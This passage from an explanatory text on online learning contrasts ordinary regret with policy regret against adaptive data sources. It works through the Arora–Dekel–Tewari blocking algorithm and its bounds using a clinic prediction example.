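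Exponential weights wouldn't reliably find the more accurate prediction either. If it starts by telling clearly more than a third of patients "progression", the outcomes will probably favour that answer and the algorithm will drift towards it. If it starts well below a third, it will probably settle on "no progression". It has low regret in both cases. In performative prediction, a classifier that a learner settles on with low regret is a stable point, which need not be the optimal one.

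Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, therefore proposed a different comparison. Let $f_t(h_1,\dots,h_t)$ be the learner's loss in round $t$ if it has used the rules $h_1,\dots,h_t$ up to then. The two kinds of regret subtract different quantities from the learner's total loss:

$$\text{ordinary regret: }\min_h\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(h_1,\dots,h_{t-1},h)\qquad\text{policy regret: }\min_h\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(h,\dots,h)$$

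In the first sum, the source reacts to the learner's past predictions even though the competitor made different ones, which can't happen. In the second, the source reacts to the competitor. The clinic that always predicts "no progression" has a policy regret of about 1,000 errors. Arora and colleagues add that a learner can even achieve low ordinary regret by provoking the source until every rule fails, because its competitors then score equally badly. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) goes further and denies that ordinary regret has any natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent. That seems too harsh, because low ordinary regret at least shows that no fixed rule would have done much better on the cases that arrived.

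### What policy regret can recover

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every source. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent who remembers only the learner's first move. If the learner starts with a particular rule, it incurs a loss of 1 in every later round whatever it does. Otherwise, its loss is always 0. With two rules, the opponent can penalize the one the learner is more likely to start with, so the expected policy regret is about $T/2$ or more. The ordinary regret is zero because all rules have the same loss in any given round.

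If the source forgets, the learner can recover. Suppose its reaction depends only on the current rule and the last $m$ rules used. The learner divides time into blocks of $\tau$ rounds and uses a single rule throughout each block. Only the first $m$ rounds of a block still show the effects of the previous rule. After that, the source behaves as if the learner had always used the present one. At the end of the block, the learner passes the average loss to an ordinary algorithm, which treats the block as one round. If that algorithm has a regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

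$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau$$

Longer blocks reduce the second term, but they leave fewer rounds for learning.

The learner also gets less information than before. Exponential weights checks all rules against every example, but here using a different rule would have produced different examples. So the learner sees only the losses of the rule it used, which is called bandit feedback. For $k$ rules, Arora and colleagues obtain a policy regret of about $(m+1)(7k\ln k)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. In 2014, Dekel and other colleagues proved that the $T^{2/3}$ rate is essentially the best possible in general.

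This guarantee is much weaker than the one for ordinary regret. For 100 rules, 10,000 rounds and a memory of one round, the formula gives a bound of 13,700 errors, compared with 152 for ordinary regret. Since 13,700 is more than the number of rounds, the bound guarantees nothing. With only the clinic's two predictions, the bound is 4.3 errors per 100 patients after a million patients. It takes about 78,000 patients for the bound to fall below 10 errors per 100, the difference between the two predictions.

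In many sources, past events also affect the data for too long. The police record depends on every past patrol, and a customer whom a bank has wrongly refused may never come back. A lender also doesn't find out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so it can't count its errors.

Finally, the learner has to try each rule on real cases long enough to see how the source reacts. With a million patients in total, the clinic would use blocks of 47. To find out that "progression" is the more accurate prediction, it would have to give that prediction to whole blocks of patients, and about 14 more people in each of those blocks would become ill.
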